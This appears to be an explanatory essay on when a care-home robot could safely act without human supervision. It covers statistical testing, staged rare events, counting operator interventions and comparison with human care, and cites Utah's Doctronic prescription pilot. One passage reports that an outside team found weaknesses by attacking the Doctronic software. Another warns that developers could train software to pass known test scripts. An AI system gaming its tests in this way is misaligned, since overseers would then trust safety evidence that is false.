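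The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but repeated conversations with the same few people are not. If the software fails because of a resident's accent, it may fail every time with that resident and never with a neighbour. For that kind of failure, 3,000 conversations with 40 residents amount to about 40 trials, so the limit on the share of new residents it might affect is about 7%. Subgroups need their own limits too, a point that *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* makes about drug safety. If only 150 of the 3,000 conversations were with people who have slurred speech, having no failures supports a limit of 2% for them, not 0.1%.

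A count of successful interactions can overstate a robot's reliability if most of them were easy. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calculates that a car would need to drive 30 million miles to show that it causes fatal accidents no more often than a human driver. It adds that developers could accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads. Similarly, 3,000 chats about the weather in a care home would be weak evidence that a robot can handle sensitive conversations.

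### Testing for events that almost never happen

Suppose a resident makes an allegation of abuse once in every 500 conversations (another invented figure). In 3,000 conversations, the home could expect about six allegations. If the robot handled all six well, the upper limit on its rate of mishandling them would still be 39%. To support a limit of 0.1%, the home would need 3,000 natural allegations. That would take 1.5 million conversations, or about 205 years at 20 conversations a day.

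The home therefore has to stage allegations with actors. If the robot handles 300 varied ones without a failure, the home can claim that it would mishandle at most about 1% of similar allegations. Multiplying this by the frequency of allegations gives at most

0.01 × 1/500 = 1 mishandled allegation in 50,000 conversations

or one in almost seven years.

Simulation can concentrate on rare physical events in the same way. Suppose a resident's knee gives way once in every 1,000 times they stand up. If designers simulate 1,000 stands in which the knee gives way, and 40 end in a fall, the robot's overall fall rate from this cause is 0.001 × 0.04, or one fall in 25,000 stands. They would need to simulate about a million randomly chosen stands to see as many falls. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applies a more sophisticated version of this idea to cars. It scores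 each simulated motorway drive by how close the vehicles came to colliding, and compares its estimates of rare-event probabilities with those from plain random sampling.

Near misses are also useful outside simulation. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) lists near-collisions among the alternatives to waiting for real accidents, because proving safety from the observed accident rate would take an infeasible amount of driving. In the home, a near miss might be a resident's sudden grab at the robot's arm, or a double dose that she noticed herself.

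People who try to make a system fail can find problems that ordinary use has not revealed. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but it also reported that an outside team had found potential weaknesses by attacking the software. The office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. Care-home residents rarely try to trick a robot, but a visitor might, and a confused resident can say things that no designer expected.

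Staged tests have some limits that running more of them won't fix. They can't show how often residents make allegations, so the figure of one in 500 has to come from another source. An actor may say clearly that the night carer twists her arm, while a real resident might say only that he is "a bit rough" and then change the subject. Test writers also can't include a danger that none of them has imagined. A developer who has seen the scripts can train the software to pass them, so the home should keep some scripts secret.

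A session with an actor also cannot reproduce effects that develop over months, such as a resident coming to trust the robot so much that she stops telling the nurses about her pain. Only monitoring during long-term use can reveal such effects.

### Counting the failures that operators prevented

A supervised robot can have a spotless record because its operators catch its mistakes. Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem when they interpret disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that fewer disengagements per mile do not imply a safer car. In the care home, interventions could halve because the software improved or because the operators stopped paying attention.

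To estimate what would have happened without an operator, the home needs a record of what the software was about to do each time the operator took over. Testers can then recreate that moment with an actor or a simulated resident and let a copy of the software continue from there. Nurses can judge the result without knowing why the operator stepped in. If they cannot tell whether harm would have followed, the home should count the case as a failure.

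Suppose operators intervened 45 times in 3,000 reminders and nobody recorded a serious error. On replay, 12 of the interventions prevented serious errors, 28 were unnecessary and five were unclear. Counting the unclear cases as failures gives a total of 17, or 0.57% of reminders, with an upper limit of about 0.85%. A supplier that counted no interventions as failures would claim an upper limit of 0.1%.

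This count leaves out the errors that operators missed. If staged tests suggest that operators catch 80% of errors, 17 prevented errors imply a total of about 21, so about four reached residents unrecorded. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that before drawing conclusions from a count of zero, researchers ask how thoroughly the study looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. For medicine reminders, a nurse could count the tablets left in the box each week to find missed and double doses that recordings of conversations don't show.

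### When supervision has to return

Permission to act without supervision should lapse when the conditions behind it change.

| Event | What returns to supervision |
|---|---|
| A serious failure | The act, for every resident, until the home understands the cause |
| A software update | Every act that the update could affect |
| A new group of residents | The act, for that group |
| New furniture, equipment or rooms | Physical acts in those places |
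| More near misses, or a bad result in the sample checks | The act concerned |
| Fewer carers nearby | Any act whose limits relied on a carer coming quickly |

Updates are the hardest of these to manage. At 20 conversations a day, a monthly software update would replace each version after about 600 conversations, which can support a limit of 0.5% at best. A supplier may also change a language model on its own server without announcing it. Michelle Mello, a health-policy researcher at Stanford University, calls a related risk in the Utah pilot "scope creep". TechTarget reports her concern that once people have accepted a tool, its vendor may be able to change it significantly without the same scrutiny.

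The home's contract should require notice of every change and let the home postpone any that are not urgent. After an update, the supplier can rerun every staged test in simulation overnight. For the next few weeks, the home can require an operator to approve the robot's actions, especially those the update could affect. An urgent security fix should not wait for these checks, but the robot can return to supervision on the day the fix is installed.

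Utah has withdrawn permission for individual medicines without ending the whole pilot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the state took several off Doctronic's list in response to safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A care home could avoid a similar dispute by consulting its nurses and the residents' families before step 1.

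To be able to restore supervision, a home also needs either standby operators or enough carers to take over the act themselves. If it cancels its contract with the operators on the day it lets the robot perform an act unsupervised, it cannot bring them back on the morning of a bad update.

### Comparing the robot with the care that residents get

To decide whether to use the robot, the home needs to consider what would happen without it as well as how often it fails. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) takes this approach to whether Doctronic's software should have access to a patient's full health record. It considers the advantages of access alongside the information American clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions, rather than the information an ideal doctor would have.

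In the care home, a resident who doesn't have the robot's arm to hold may get help from a carer, wait a long time, or get up by herself. Suppose that 10,000 stands lead to one fall when a carer helps, three when the robot helps, and 20 when residents stand alone. Carers currently reach residents in time for 80% of stands.

| Arrangement | Falls per 10,000 stands |
|---|---|
| Carers for 80%, nobody for 20% (now) | 4.8 |
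| Robot for everyone | 3.0 |
| Carers for 80%, robot for 20% | 1.4 |
| Carers for 40%, robot for 60% | 2.2 |
| Carers for everyone | 1.0 |

With these invented figures, the robot is three times as dangerous as a carer but still prevents most of the falls if it helps only when no carer is available. If the home then cuts staff until carers help with only 40% of stands, falls rise from 1.4 to 2.2. A manager could still truthfully tell families that this is better than the original 4.8. The home should therefore also have to compare the robot with the care it could afford but has chosen not to provide.

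Real figures would require a comparison group, because some residents will fall whatever the home does. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had a liver problem, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected 16 liver problems in such a group even without the drug, so they also followed similar patients who did not receive it.

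Robot research often lacks this kind of comparison. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics* (Figliano, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 19 studies of robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking that is less severe than dementia. The studies focused on whether people accepted the robots rather than whether the robots helped, and the review listed missing control groups among the studies' weaknesses. In one of the better comparisons, with 135 older volunteers, memory and mood improved more with robot-assisted training than with traditional training. In another, with 48 people, the robot group improved more at planning and similar skills, but the traditional group improved more in visual memory. Neither result shows how much either kind of training helped compared with no training.

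### Whether supervision should ever end

Clabaugh and Matarić argue in *Escaping Oz* that controlling a robot through an operator "becomes intractable" when people need long-term support in their own surroundings, as older people do if they want to keep living at home. Cost also counts against continuous remote operation. If a care home's two robots each work 12 hours a day with a dedicated operator at a hypothetical €25 an hour, the operators cost €219,000 a year. For the same money, the home could pay carers at that rate to be in the room for the same hours. Continuous remote operation therefore makes little financial sense unless operators are much cheaper than carers or can do something carers cannot.

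Long-term help also has to change with the person. Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children*, developed a way for a robot in the homes of autistic children to learn each child's needs as they change. Keeping up with those changes would be a lot of work for operators working in shifts. However, a robot that keeps learning will gradually behave differently from how it did when it passed its tests. A care home could let the robot learn which songs a resident likes but keep its rules for calling a nurse fixed.

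Cost is a convincing reason to automate greetings, reminiscing and daily reminders, which take up many hours, but a weak reason to automate the most sensitive acts, which are rare or short. The home may have to tell residents of a death only ten times a year, and giving an operator's full attention to helping residents stand 20 times a day takes less than an hour, so care can be affordable without automating either.

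A more gradual view is that supervision should end for each act once the evidence for that act is good enough. Needless supervision does some harm because an operator sees and hears the resident, and sometimes overrides a robot that was right. Deciding act by act also allows the home to let the robot greet residents unsupervised within weeks while it continues to test reminders. It also forces people to give reasons for the autonomy they allow, and Elbeleidy, Mott and Williams (2022) argue that those who study socially assistive robots have thought too little about how much autonomy is appropriate.

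This approach works well for greetings and reminders, whose failures the home can define and count. Reminiscing is harder because a resident may allege abuse during the conversation. Pleasant chats about dancing don't show that the robot can handle this, so the home has to test the conversation together with the handover to a trained person, and keep the robot supervised if the handover fails.

Others argue that a responsible person should always be involved in some acts, however good the robot's record. The American College of Physicians objects to letting software approve prescription renewals on its own, partly because a routine request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks. A robot could respond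 correctly every morning for a month when a resident says "I've had those", while nobody realises that her memory is failing. Utah's agreement partly addresses this by limiting how often a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician. The home could similarly have a nurse give the reminder in person once a week.

For other acts, the case for involving a responsible person does not depend on how often the robot makes mistakes. Maure and Bruno cite a recommendation for less autonomous robots where a task needs a clear chain of accountability. An allegation of abuse needs to reach someone with the authority to take the carer off the next shift, which the robot lacks even if it understands every word. A resident whose husband has died may want to hear the news from someone who can grieve with her or answer for how he was treated, and a robot could do neither, however well it chose its words.

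Naming a responsible person does little good if that person takes no part in the act. Under Utah's agreement, the licensing authority will not discipline clinicians merely for being named as the prescriber on prescriptions the software renews. This is fair to clinicians, who may never have seen the case, but it means that naming them does little to protect the patient. A nurse responsible for a home robot's reminders needs time to read the sample checks and the power to stop the robot.

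Even if a person must always supervise sensitive conversations, the robot should respond when nobody is free. If a resident tells it at three in the morning that she wants to die, it should answer her, keep her company and call for help at once. When the robot helps her out of her chair, the responsible person should be a carer close enough to take her arm, even if the remote operator is no longer needed.
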